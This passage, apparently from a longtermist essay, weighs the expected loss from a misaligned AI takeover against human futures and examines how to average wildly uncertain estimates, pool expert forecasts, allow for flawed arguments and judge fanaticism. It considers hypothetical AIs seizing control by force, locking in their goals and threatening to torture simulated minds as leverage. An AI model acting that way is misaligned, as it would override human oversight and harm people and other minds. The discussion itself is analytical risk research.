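### How equal would the two futures have to be?

One commenter replied that the long-run loss disappears only if the AI's future and humanity's future are almost exactly equal in value. With Newberry's headline estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> future lives, if the AI's future were worse by one part in a billion, the loss would still be 10<sup>21</sup> lives, over 100 billion times the number of people alive today. The long-run difference would be smaller than the loss of eight billion lives only if the two futures matched to within about one part in 10<sup>20</sup>.

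This shows that the actual difference is almost certainly enormous, but not which future is better. Barnett thinks nobody has good evidence either way, and that an AI civilisation could be far more or far less valuable than a human one. If it is equally likely to be worth twice as much as a human one or nothing, the difference is certain to be 10<sup>30</sup> lives in one direction or the other, but the expected difference is zero.

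The expected loss is zero only if the probabilities balance exactly. If the worthless outcome has a 51% probability and the better one 49%, the expected loss is 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives. Barnett would presumably say that nobody can tell 51% from 49% on a question like this, and that's hard to dispute. But this makes the size of the loss uncertain, and is only a weak reason to treat it as zero.

Other commenters thought the evidence wasn't balanced. One argued that AIs probably won't care about the things people care about, so their universe would be worse by our standards. Barnett asked whose standards those were, since people disagree, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. This reply works well against someone who wants humans in charge for its own sake, but less well against someone who cares about the welfare of all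 minds and thinks that most possible goals have nothing to do with welfare. Many people at least sometimes want others to be happy, and a misaligned AI might not.

Barnett also argues that present actions may not predictably change the long run. If AI will eventually take control whatever people do, preventing a takeover this century only delays it. A century's delay might then be worth about ten billion lives on Earth, even if the AI's future is worthless. Barnett compares claims about the next billion years to claims about housing policy, where experts can't agree on the effects over 20 or 30 years.

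AI may be an unusual case, however. Housing policy is hard to predict partly because later governments can reverse it. An AI that controlled the galaxy and protected its own goals could prevent anyone from reversing its decisions. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) lists advanced AI among the things that might lock in one set of values. If so, the goals of the first AI to take control could matter for as long as its civilisation lasts. It's less clear that a delay would improve those goals.

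### Four kinds of successor

The table uses the same 10<sup>30</sup> lives and treats a good human life as one unit of value. Eight billion people also die in every case, but this loss is too small to affect the other figures.

| The AI's civilisation | Value relative to the human future | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|
| No conscious minds | 0 | 10<sup>30</sup> lives |
| As many lives, as good as ours | 1 | None |
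| As many lives, twice as good | 2 | A gain of 10<sup>30</sup> lives |
| As many lives, as bad as ours would be good | −1 | 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> lives |

Bostrom warned of a technologically advanced society with no conscious beings to benefit from it, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry rests on a confusion about consciousness. Many people who worry about AI risk also believe that consciousness depends on what a system computes, not what it is made of. If they are right, advanced AIs would probably be conscious too.

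But even if a computer can be conscious, a misaligned AI might have little use for conscious minds. It could fill the galaxy with factories and simple control software and run only a few minds that feel anything. If it supported 1% as many conscious lives as people would have, 99% of the value would be lost even if all those lives were good.

**Lives as good as ours.** Barnett's comparison with a change of generations fits this case best, and Greaves also thinks that such a replacement need not be a catastrophe. Barnett thinks that without evidence, we should suspend judgement about whether AI lives would be equally good.

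**Better lives.** Barnett also suggests that AIs might follow utilitarian values more closely than people do, and so might devote more of the galaxy's resources to making minds happy. But if people kept control, they could make the same choice later, after learning more about AI minds. An AI that took control by force would be unlikely to give it back. Even somebody who hopes AI will eventually inherit the galaxy therefore has a reason to avoid a takeover now.

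Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, discuss a similar benefit of waiting, which they call option value. Future people could decide against settling space if they found it would do harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this adds only moderate value, because people wise and unselfish enough to hold back would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, and in the worst futures such people would not be the ones deciding.

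A misaligned AI could cause vast suffering without being cruel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that it would probably settle space and might create huge numbers of digital minds as tools, for example to do work or run experiments. If its goals had nothing to do with welfare, it would be indifferent to whether those minds suffered.

Nobody knows how minds designed by an AI would feel. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure in animals, but it wouldn't have shaped these minds. Anthis suggests that designers might leave out the capacity to suffer if a task didn't need it, but also worries that the minds able to suffer may be small, strange and powerless, as farmed animals are now. An AI might also threaten to torture simulated minds to make a rival hand over resources, though it might rarely have to carry out the threat.

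The suffering of a small share of minds could outweigh the good in all the others' lives. Anthis notes that the most intense pain people can imagine tends to seem larger to them than the most intense pleasure. Suppose a life of agony is 100 times as bad as an ordinary good life is good. If 1% of the AI's minds lived in agony and the rest had ordinary good lives, the total would be slightly below zero.

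To calculate the expected loss, an assessor has to assign each case a probability. Suppose the AI's civilisation has a 30% chance of having no conscious minds, a 40% chance of having lives as good as ours, a 20% chance of having lives twice as good, and a 10% chance of having lives that are bad to the same degree that ours would be good. The expected loss is 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> lives. If the better lives are five times as good as ours, the same probabilities give an expected *gain* of 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> lives. We currently have no way to determine, by experiment or forecast, which multiple to use.

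### What if the human future would be bad?

The table assumes that a galaxy settled by people would be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz tested this with a simple model that added up the welfare of today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals if they all spread through space. The total was positive when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number.

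Using the square root makes small animals count for much more. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts for a ten-thousandth as much when weighted by neuron count, but a hundredth as much when weighted by the square root of that count. There are many more small animals than people, and the authors think most views that count only welfare would judge wild animals' lives to be bad overall. They warn that changing some of their other assumptions, in which they had little confidence, could reverse the answer again.

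Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic when they consider what future people would want. Over time, people might care about the same things we would on reflection, or about things we consider neutral, but they seem very unlikely to want exactly what we think is bad. People with the power to shape the galaxy would therefore be likely to create more happiness than suffering on purpose. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that human settlement of space would be good according to most welfare-based views, but not an overwhelming majority.

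Anthis is more pessimistic, citing humanity's treatment of animals and the many reasons future people might have for creating minds that suffer, including entertainment, revenge and forced labour. Anthis scored the arguments on both sides and combined the scores in various ways. The total for human expansion was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. Anthis advises treating all such estimates with great caution.

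If the human future would be as bad as the table assumes it would be good, its value is −1, and replacing it with an AI civilisation without conscious minds would be an improvement worth 10<sup>30</sup> lives. But an AI civilisation could also be worse than the human one. If it were three times as bad, the takeover would cause a loss of 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> lives, so pessimism about the human future isn't enough reason to welcome an AI takeover.

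Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that on nearly all moral views, settlement guided by human values would be better than settlement by an AI with arbitrary goals. So they think even someone who expects human settlement to do harm should probably want to prevent a misaligned AI. That seems right for suffering that comes from indifference, since at least some people would object to it. It's less clear for suffering inflicted on purpose, because people sometimes want revenge, and an AI whose only goal was to build more machines would have no such motive. Someone worried mainly about deliberate cruelty could reasonably expect the human future to be worse.

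### Who else might be in the way

A misaligned AI that spread from Earth might also harm other civilisations that already exist. The number of victims depends on how common civilisations are, which is extremely uncertain, and on how far and fast the AI spreads. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) connects these factors in a model that divides civilisations into "grabby" ones, which keep expanding and visibly change the regions they control, and quiet ones, which don't.

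The model has three inputs:

- **The number of hard steps.** Life has to pass several very unlikely steps before it can produce an expanding civilisation. The chance that this has happened by a given time rises as a power of the time elapsed. Dates from Earth's history suggest a power between about 3 and 12. With the middle value of 6, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.
- **How often expanding civilisations appear.** If most civilisations could arise trillions of years from now, humanity is surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by suggesting that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, so that later ones like ours never get the chance to appear in empty space. They treat today as a typical date for such a civilisation to begin, which sets how often they appear.
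- **Their speed.** Slow expansion would leave huge and obvious alien regions in our sky. If aliens travel at close to light speed, however, they arrive soon after the first sign of them, so few observers ever see them coming. We see nothing, so Hanson and colleagues infer that they move at more than half the speed of light.

On these inputs, about one expanding civilisation appears per million galaxies. Each eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and ours would meet another in roughly 200 million to two billion years. Most of those galaxies are small, so each civilisation's territory would hold as many stars as 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways. An AI from Earth could take a territory of that size before meeting another expanding civilisation.

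Its victims before then would be quiet civilisations. According to Hanson and colleagues, there would have to be more than ten million quiet civilisations for every expanding one before we should expect even one other to be active in the Milky Way now, assuming that each lasts a million years. The expected number rises in proportion to that ratio, which gives these rough figures:

| Quiet civilisations per expanding one | Active now in the Milky Way | Active now in the AI's eventual territory |
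|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 to 3 |
| 10 million | 1 | 100 to 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 10,000 to 3 million |

If the ratio is ten million and each civilisation has ten billion members, an AI that wiped them all out would kill between a trillion and 300 trillion individuals. That is at least 100 times Earth's population, but a tiny fraction of 10<sup>30</sup> lives.

If only one civilisation in ten million ever gives rise to an expanding one, the chance that humans or their AI will do so is presumably also about one in ten million. Somebody who thinks that Earth will probably produce a galactic civilisation should therefore expect the Milky Way to be otherwise empty. The harm to neighbours is likely to be large only if an AI from Earth is unlikely to reach them.

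The speed at which an AI expands affects how long its victims have to prepare. Suppose an AI sets out towards a civilisation a million light years away. At half the speed of light, it arrives a million years after the light that reveals its departure. At 99% of light speed, the warning is only about 10,000 years. In the model, halving everyone's speed also halves the distance between expanding civilisations, so each controls an eighth as much space.

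The speed estimate assumes that expanding aliens are easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand in ways that are hard to detect, so an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that if expanding civilisations make only subtle changes, we can't infer their speed from the sky. These civilisations could then be slower and closer than the main results suggest.

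### Aliens as replacements

Other civilisations could also reduce the loss from human extinction. If humanity died out and left no AI behind, aliens might eventually settle the Milky Way instead. Their arrival would be one of Tarsney's nullifying events.

Hanson and colleagues' estimates imply that aliens would take roughly 400 million to 4 billion years to arrive, about twice as long as if humanity had expanded to meet them halfway. This estimate of the loss assumes that the 10<sup>30</sup> human lives would have been spread evenly over Newberry's 2.5 trillion years. If the aliens arrived after a billion years and lived equally good lives, only the first billion years would be lost, which is 1/2,500 of the total, or 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> lives. If their lives were only half as good as ours, the loss would be equivalent to about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> human lives, so the quality of the replacement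 matters far more than how soon it comes.

This weakens Barnett's contrast between asteroids and AI. An asteroid would leave the galaxy free for another civilisation, but a misaligned AI might keep others out permanently. If it did, and had no conscious minds, all 10<sup>30</sup> lives would be lost, 2,500 times as many as if an asteroid wiped us out and happy aliens later arrived. An AI civilisation with lives as good as ours would be better than either outcome, because it would start filling the galaxy almost immediately.

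## How to average estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude

Bostrom thought the reachable universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> lives, while the population projection that Thorstad relies on has only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born. Someone who thinks either could be right has to combine numbers that differ by more than 47 orders of magnitude. An expected loss is a mean, and when estimates are this far apart, the mean depends almost entirely on the largest one and how likely it is to be right.

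### Why the mean follows the largest scenario

Each scenario adds its size times its probability to the mean. If a future with ten times as many people is half as likely, it adds five times as much. Larger scenarios therefore add more than smaller ones as long as each tenfold rise in size cuts the probability less than tenfold.

People often describe uncertainty of this kind with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the true number is within *s* orders of magnitude of the median. The mean of a lognormal is the median times e<sup>σ²/2</sup>, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Since σ is *s* × ln 10, or about 2.3*s*,

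mean ÷ median = 10<sup>1.15*s*²</sup>

Because *s* is squared, the gap grows very quickly:

| *s* | Mean ÷ median | Probability of the large outcomes that supply half the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1 in 90 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 3 | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1 in 400 billion |
| 5 | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1 in 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

An assessor who chooses a lognormal with *s* = 3 probably has a rough idea of the median and of how far off it might be. But half the mean comes from outcomes with a combined probability of 1 in 400 billion, and the assessor is unlikely to have any opinion about those.

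If the median is 10<sup>16</sup> lives and *s* is 5, the mean is 6 × 10<sup>44</sup>, but half of it comes from futures with more than 10<sup>73</sup> lives, far more than even Bostrom thought possible. Ruling out everything above his 10<sup>58</sup> lowers the mean to about 6 × 10<sup>41</sup>. A ceiling of 5 × 10<sup>40</sup>, the corrected estimate for biological people in the Milky Way, lowers it to about 10<sup>34</sup>. The median stays at 10<sup>16</sup> in both cases. An assessor could easily add a ceiling as an afterthought, even though it can lower the mean by more than ten orders of magnitude.

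The median is no better as a measure of what is at stake. Suppose there were a 51% chance that humanity stays on Earth and 10<sup>14</sup> more people are born, and a 49% chance that it fills the galaxy. The median would be 10<sup>14</sup>, even if the galaxy could hold a billion times more people than estimated.

### Ranges instead of best guesses

The best-known attempt to account for such wide uncertainty is *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars, which suggests that there should be many alien civilisations, and the lack of any sign of one. The paper argues that the conflict arises because people multiply single best guesses and forget how uncertain each one is.

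"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives the example of a made-up galaxy of 100 billion stars. Nine things have to go right for a civilisation to appear around a star, and the probability of each could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a one-in-a-billion chance per star, so we should expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. But if we draw each of the nine probabilities at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

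Both calculations give a mean of 100 civilisations, but drawing from the ranges spreads the probability out. A few draws give a very crowded galaxy, many give one that is nearly or completely empty, and the median is about nine civilisations.

Sandberg and colleagues then did this for the real Drake equation in two ways. First they randomly picked one of scientists' published guesses for each of its seven factors, multiplied the guesses together, and repeated this many times. Then they replaced the published guesses with their own ranges. The widest was a lognormal with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, for how often life begins on a suitable planet. Finally, they updated the results to account for what astronomers have and haven't seen.

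| Expected number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way | Mean | Median | Chance it is below one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
| Their own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |
| Their own ranges, given nobody within about 59 light years | 78,000 | 0.005 | 57% |
| Their own ranges, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 0.07 | 8 × 10<sup>−35</sup> | 99.6% |

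The average can therefore be 27 million civilisations even if we are more likely than not to be alone. A lognormal with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude and no upper limit would have a mean about 10<sup>2,878</sup> times its median. The mean here stays at 27 million because the fraction of planets where life begins can't, by definition, exceed 100%. Any limit on the number of future lives would instead depend on guesses about technology.

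The means in the table also show how much one observation can change such an average. Accounting for the fact that we see no alien settlers reduces the mean almost 400-million-fold, because it makes the crowded galaxies that supplied nearly all of the mean very unlikely. The exact figure is uncertain because, as Sandberg and colleagues warn, settlement is hard to fit into the Drake equation. The reduction changes the estimate of how many alien civilisations a misaligned AI might harm from millions to probably none. Nobody can make a similar observation about humanity's own future, so its largest scenarios stay in the average.

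### Two rules for combining experts

Suppose one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million. The arithmetic mean, which adds the two and divides by two, is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root, is 1 in 10,000. If the second expert lowers their estimate to 1 in a trillion, the arithmetic mean is still about 1 in 200, but the geometric mean falls to 1 in 10 million.

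The choice of mean matters even more for the number of lives. For estimates of 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup>, the arithmetic mean is 5 × 10<sup>39</sup> and the geometric mean is 10<sup>27</sup>.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic rule. If one of the two experts is right and you have no idea which, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1 in 100, so the overall risk is at least 1 in 200, however low the other estimate is. The arithmetic rule also limits the damage from a bad source. One careless expert among ten can't move the arithmetic mean by more than ten percentage points, but can bring a geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero by giving a low enough number.

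The post's other objection is that geometric averages of probabilities may not sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric rule usually averages odds, where a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. It gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A commenter replied that one can rescale the answers to reach 100%. The author answered that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

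The case for the geometric rule is that an extreme estimate may reflect real knowledge. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two coin tosses, where one person sees the first land heads and another sees the second land tails. Between them, they know the result was heads then tails. The geometric rule gives that result a probability of 100%. With the example's starting probabilities, the arithmetic rule gives it only a third and divides the rest between two results that one observer or the other has ruled out.

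They also imagine two people estimating a coin's bias, one of whom has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 heads in a different 100. The arithmetic average of their beliefs has two peaks, near 30% and 70%. The geometric average has one peak, at 50%, which matches the combined evidence, but it reflects only the confidence that 100 tosses would justify, rather than 200. Pettigrew and Weisberg think the example gives geometric averaging only limited support, because other rules handle it equally well and it would be simpler for the two people to tell each other what they saw.

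Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that the geometric rule beats the arithmetic rule on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One of them also simulated experts who had seen different amounts of the same evidence. The geometric rule did better because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from the experts who had seen more evidence.

Sometimes both rules are wrong. Suppose two experts each give a claim a 50% probability, then find independent evidence against it and drop to 25%. Both rules give 25%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should be at 10%. If the experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. The same pair of estimates can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on the experts' starting points and evidence.

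For an expected loss, the arithmetic mean is the better starting point because the loss is proportional to the probability, but the weights need not be equal. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the equal-weight average is an absurdly high 1 in 100. Giving the tenth person a one-in-a-million chance of being right lowers it to about 1 in 9 million. In the catastrophe example, the geometric mean gives the same result as an arithmetic mean that gives the more worried expert only a 1% chance of being right. People who know something about the two experts can argue about whether 1% is fair, which is more useful than arguing about which mean to use.

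### Do we probably live in a low-risk world?

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applied Sandberg and colleagues' method to AI and estimated a much lower risk than most people who worry about it do. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom called themselves experts, about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Bates set no 2070 deadline, assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence, and tried to exclude disasters that people cause on purpose.

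The average answers ranged from 57%, for the chance that a misbehaving AI would disempower nearly everyone, to 97%, for the chance of strong incentives to build such systems. Multiplying the six averages gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around one in 20 gave 50% or more. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

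The results are so low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%. Even if the sixth answer is 100%, the product is still 1.3%, whereas six answers of 60% would give 4.7%.

A few respondents can also have an enormous effect. Suppose four of the 42, not necessarily the same four each time, give a very low answer at each step. Fewer than one in ten answers is then low, but about 45% of the simulations will include at least one low answer. A simulation can combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's optimism about containing a rogue AI, and so produce a risk far lower than either person's own estimate. Bates acknowledges that the method works very badly when the answers to different steps are linked.

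Answers of 0% and 100% also cause problems. Bates replaced them with 1% and 99% because the calculation used odds, which are zero at 0% and undefined at 100%. Otherwise, a single simulation containing a 0% would have reduced the geometric mean of all 5,000 to zero.

Sandberg and colleagues dissolved the Fermi paradox using an ordinary average, not a geometric mean. In effect, they calculated the chance of an empty galaxy for each possible number of civilisations and averaged the results. Doing the same for AI means taking the ordinary average of the simulated risks. Because the simulations draw each answer independently, that average should be about 18.7%, the figure Bates started with. As in the interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, wider uncertainty lowers the median but not the mean.

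Bates said that the spread of results mattered more than any single number, and this part of the argument is sound. If the risk is either very low or very high, finding out which could save a lot of money or many lives. Someone who would pay for drastic precautions against a 40% risk might not pay for them against a 1% risk. In the simulations, one of the best clues to whether the risk was high or low was whether people could stop a misaligned AI once it had begun to gain power.

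### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any calculated probability depends on the argument behind it being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters so much for very small numbers. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A). Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The two terms are

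10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>

The total is about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A more precise calculation would barely change the total, which would still be about one in a million even if the report's figure were zero.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is wrong is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know that lives are at stake.

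Even a correct calculation can rest on a bad model. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because one form of lithium reacted in a way they had ignored. Simple mistakes also go unnoticed, like the one in Newberry's figure for the Milky Way.

Ord and colleagues' main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, but they also look at an older particle collider in New York State, which some people feared might create strange matter and destroy the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

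The safety case turned out to be flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions, and nobody could have observed a history in which the Earth had been destroyed. The New York collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

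*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave an even smaller number in a talk, putting the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10<sup>−40</sup>. For the overall risk to be that low, the chance that the physics is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is wrong, would also have to be below 10<sup>−40</sup>.

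An error could also mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They recommend finding several independent arguments, so that a mistake in one doesn't undermine the others, as the Large Hadron Collider's safety report did for black holes.

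P(X | not A) is the hardest number to choose because it depends on what you would believe if you had never read the report. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what its value should be for colliders.

For AI, the possibility of error makes the lowest estimates very hard to defend. The expert who gave a 1 in 100 billion chance of extinction within five years would need to be almost certain of an argument that nobody has set out. A 10% estimate is much less sensitive to error. A one-in-a-thousand chance of error could move it only to between 9.99% and 10.09%, though the chance of error in any argument about AI is surely far higher.

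The same reasoning applies to arguments that the galaxy will stay empty. At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity has about a 10<sup>−97</sup> chance of lasting the 100,000 years it would need to fill the Milky Way. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance that the risk is not constant, and a 1% chance of lasting that long in that case, the overall chance is 10<sup>−8</sup>. One century of a full galaxy would contain 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> lives, so it would add 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> lives to the expected total.

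Doubt tends to increase the mean, because allowing for errors in the large figures usually lowers it by much less than allowing for errors in the tiny ones raises it. A 99% chance that the galaxy can't support anyone cuts its expected population by a factor of only 100, while a small chance of error in a probability of 10<sup>−97</sup> can raise that probability by dozens of orders of magnitude.

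### Small credences in a very long future

Tarsney shows that averaging an uncertain rate before calculating with it can change the result by a factor of millions. Suppose *r*, the yearly rate of nullifying events, is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.00001. Its average is about 0.0005, and at that rate the $1 million grant to prevent extinction is worth about 0.005 units, where one unit is what the health programmes would achieve with the same money. But if we calculate the grant's value at each rate and then average the two values, the result is about 17,000 units. The second calculation is right because there is a 50% chance that the lower rate is the true one, in which case people have time to spread across a large part of the galaxy.

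Uncertainty about *r* also makes the danger appear to fall over time. If humanity has lasted 10,000 years without a nullifying event, the higher rate is now extremely unlikely, because at that rate such a long run would happen only about once in 22,000 tries.

Tarsney could have chosen a full probability distribution for every input, but the results would have depended on its tails, where there is no evidence to go on. Instead, Tarsney sets minimum probabilities that seem hard to deny:

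- at least 1 in 1,000 that people settle other stars
- if they do, at least 1 in 1,000 that *r* is one in a million per year or lower
- if they do, at least 1 in a million that each star supports 10<sup>25</sup> happy lives at a time, as in Bostrom's estimate for digital minds

All the remaining probability goes to much less favourable assumptions, such as people never leaving the Earth and an *r* of 0.001.

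The conversion for digital minds contains an error. One unit is 10,000 years of healthy life, so 10<sup>25</sup> life-years should equal 10<sup>21</sup> units, but the paper has 10<sup>20</sup>. The results that use this figure should be about ten times higher.

| Favourable possibilities included | Their combined probability | Value of the grant, as printed | Value, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
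| Settlement | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 0.000012 | 0.000012 |
| Settlement and low *r* | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 47 | 47 |
| Settlement and digital minds | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| All three | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

(Another number in the paper is inconsistent. For an *r* of 10<sup>−8</sup>, the text gives a value of 4.39 × 10<sup>12</sup> units and the table 4.49 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Tarsney's equation gives the table's figure.)

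On these assumptions, the grant's mean benefit is over a trillion times that of the health programmes, and almost all of it comes from a combination of possibilities with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. Whether anyone should act on such a mean is a separate question. Tarsney also notes that averaging over moral theories could have the same effect, since a small credence in a theory that counts every future life might outweigh all the other theories.

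A reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of the digital-minds scenario might be as low as 10<sup>−1000</sup>. Tarsney calls this overconfident, and Ord and colleagues' formula implies that no argument against digital minds could be reliable enough to justify a probability that low. But the probability could still be far below one in a million. If it were 10<sup>−20</sup>, the digital minds would add only about 0.02 units, and the grant would be worth 47 units instead of 1.6 trillion.

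## Whether tiny probabilities of vast losses should guide choices

Nearly all the value of Tarsney's $1 million grant comes from possibilities with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. A simpler case makes it easier to judge whether to act on such a figure. Suppose a government can either save a million lives for certain or take a gamble that has a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>30</sup> lives and otherwise does nothing. The gamble saves 10<sup>10</sup> lives on average, 10,000 times as many as the safe option. But it will almost certainly fail, and a million people the government could have saved will die.

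Choosing the gamble is an example of fanaticism, which lets a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh any certain, moderate outcome. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, some value V is large enough that an ε chance of V is better than *v* for certain. People who maximise expected value and think each extra life adds the same value have to accept this, because V only has to be larger than *v* ÷ ε, which is 10<sup>26</sup> lives in the example.

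Probabilities this small do come up in the debate. Bostrom once estimated that the future could hold 10<sup>54</sup> years of digital life, and supposed that the estimate had only a 1% chance of being right. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he concluded that cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" (10<sup>−20</sup>) would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives (10<sup>20</sup>), but his inputs give 10<sup>30</sup> lives if each life lasts a century.

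A common defence of maximising expected value is that it works out best in the long run. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that nearly everyone would want people to maximise consistently across a long series of moral decisions. This is convincing for gambles that succeed now and then. But if ten billion people each took the 10<sup>−20</sup> gamble every day for a million years, there would be only about a 4% chance that any of them ever succeeded. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many people making such choices, in which case some would succeed.

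### Arguments for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson doesn't trust most people's intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly even when the right answer is clear. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

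Some arguments for fanaticism don't assume that people should maximise expected value. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of giving 100 years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and the person dies that night.

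Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways out. The first is to accept fanaticism, which they call recklessness. The second is to accept timidity, the view that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability. The third is to deny that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Someone who rejects timidity can always find a better ticket that is slightly less likely to work, and a finite number of such steps leads from certainty to any probability above zero.

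Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism have trouble being consistent about scale. Suppose someone would choose a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of saving enough lives over saving one life for certain, but would not choose that chance over saving a million for certain, however many lives it might save. Multiplying the lives in the first choice by a million gives a choice of the second kind, so their preference depends on scale alone. They could avoid this by refusing the gamble however small the certain benefit. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that even a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as saving any number of lives at the lower one.

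Another of Wilkinson's arguments starts from the fact that the total value of the universe includes things nobody can change, such as what happened in ancient Egypt or on distant planets. If we are uncertain enough about their value, adding it to both options can make the gamble at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. It's then hard to deny that the gamble is better. This happens if our uncertainty follows a wide enough Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails. For the million lives, the curve would be wide enough if our estimate had an even chance of being off by more than 10<sup>26</sup> lives.

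Someone who rejects fanaticism would then have to take the gamble while uncertain, even though they know that learning the truth, whatever it was, would make them refuse. Wilkinson imagines them spending years studying the ancient Indus Valley just to reach a conclusion they could already predict.

### The costs of accepting it

Fanatics face a similar problem. One version of the St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the average, so the average is infinite, although any actual result is finite. Two separate gambles of this kind are equally good before either is decided. But once one is decided, a fanatic who maximises expected value would rather have the undecided one, whatever the result of the first.

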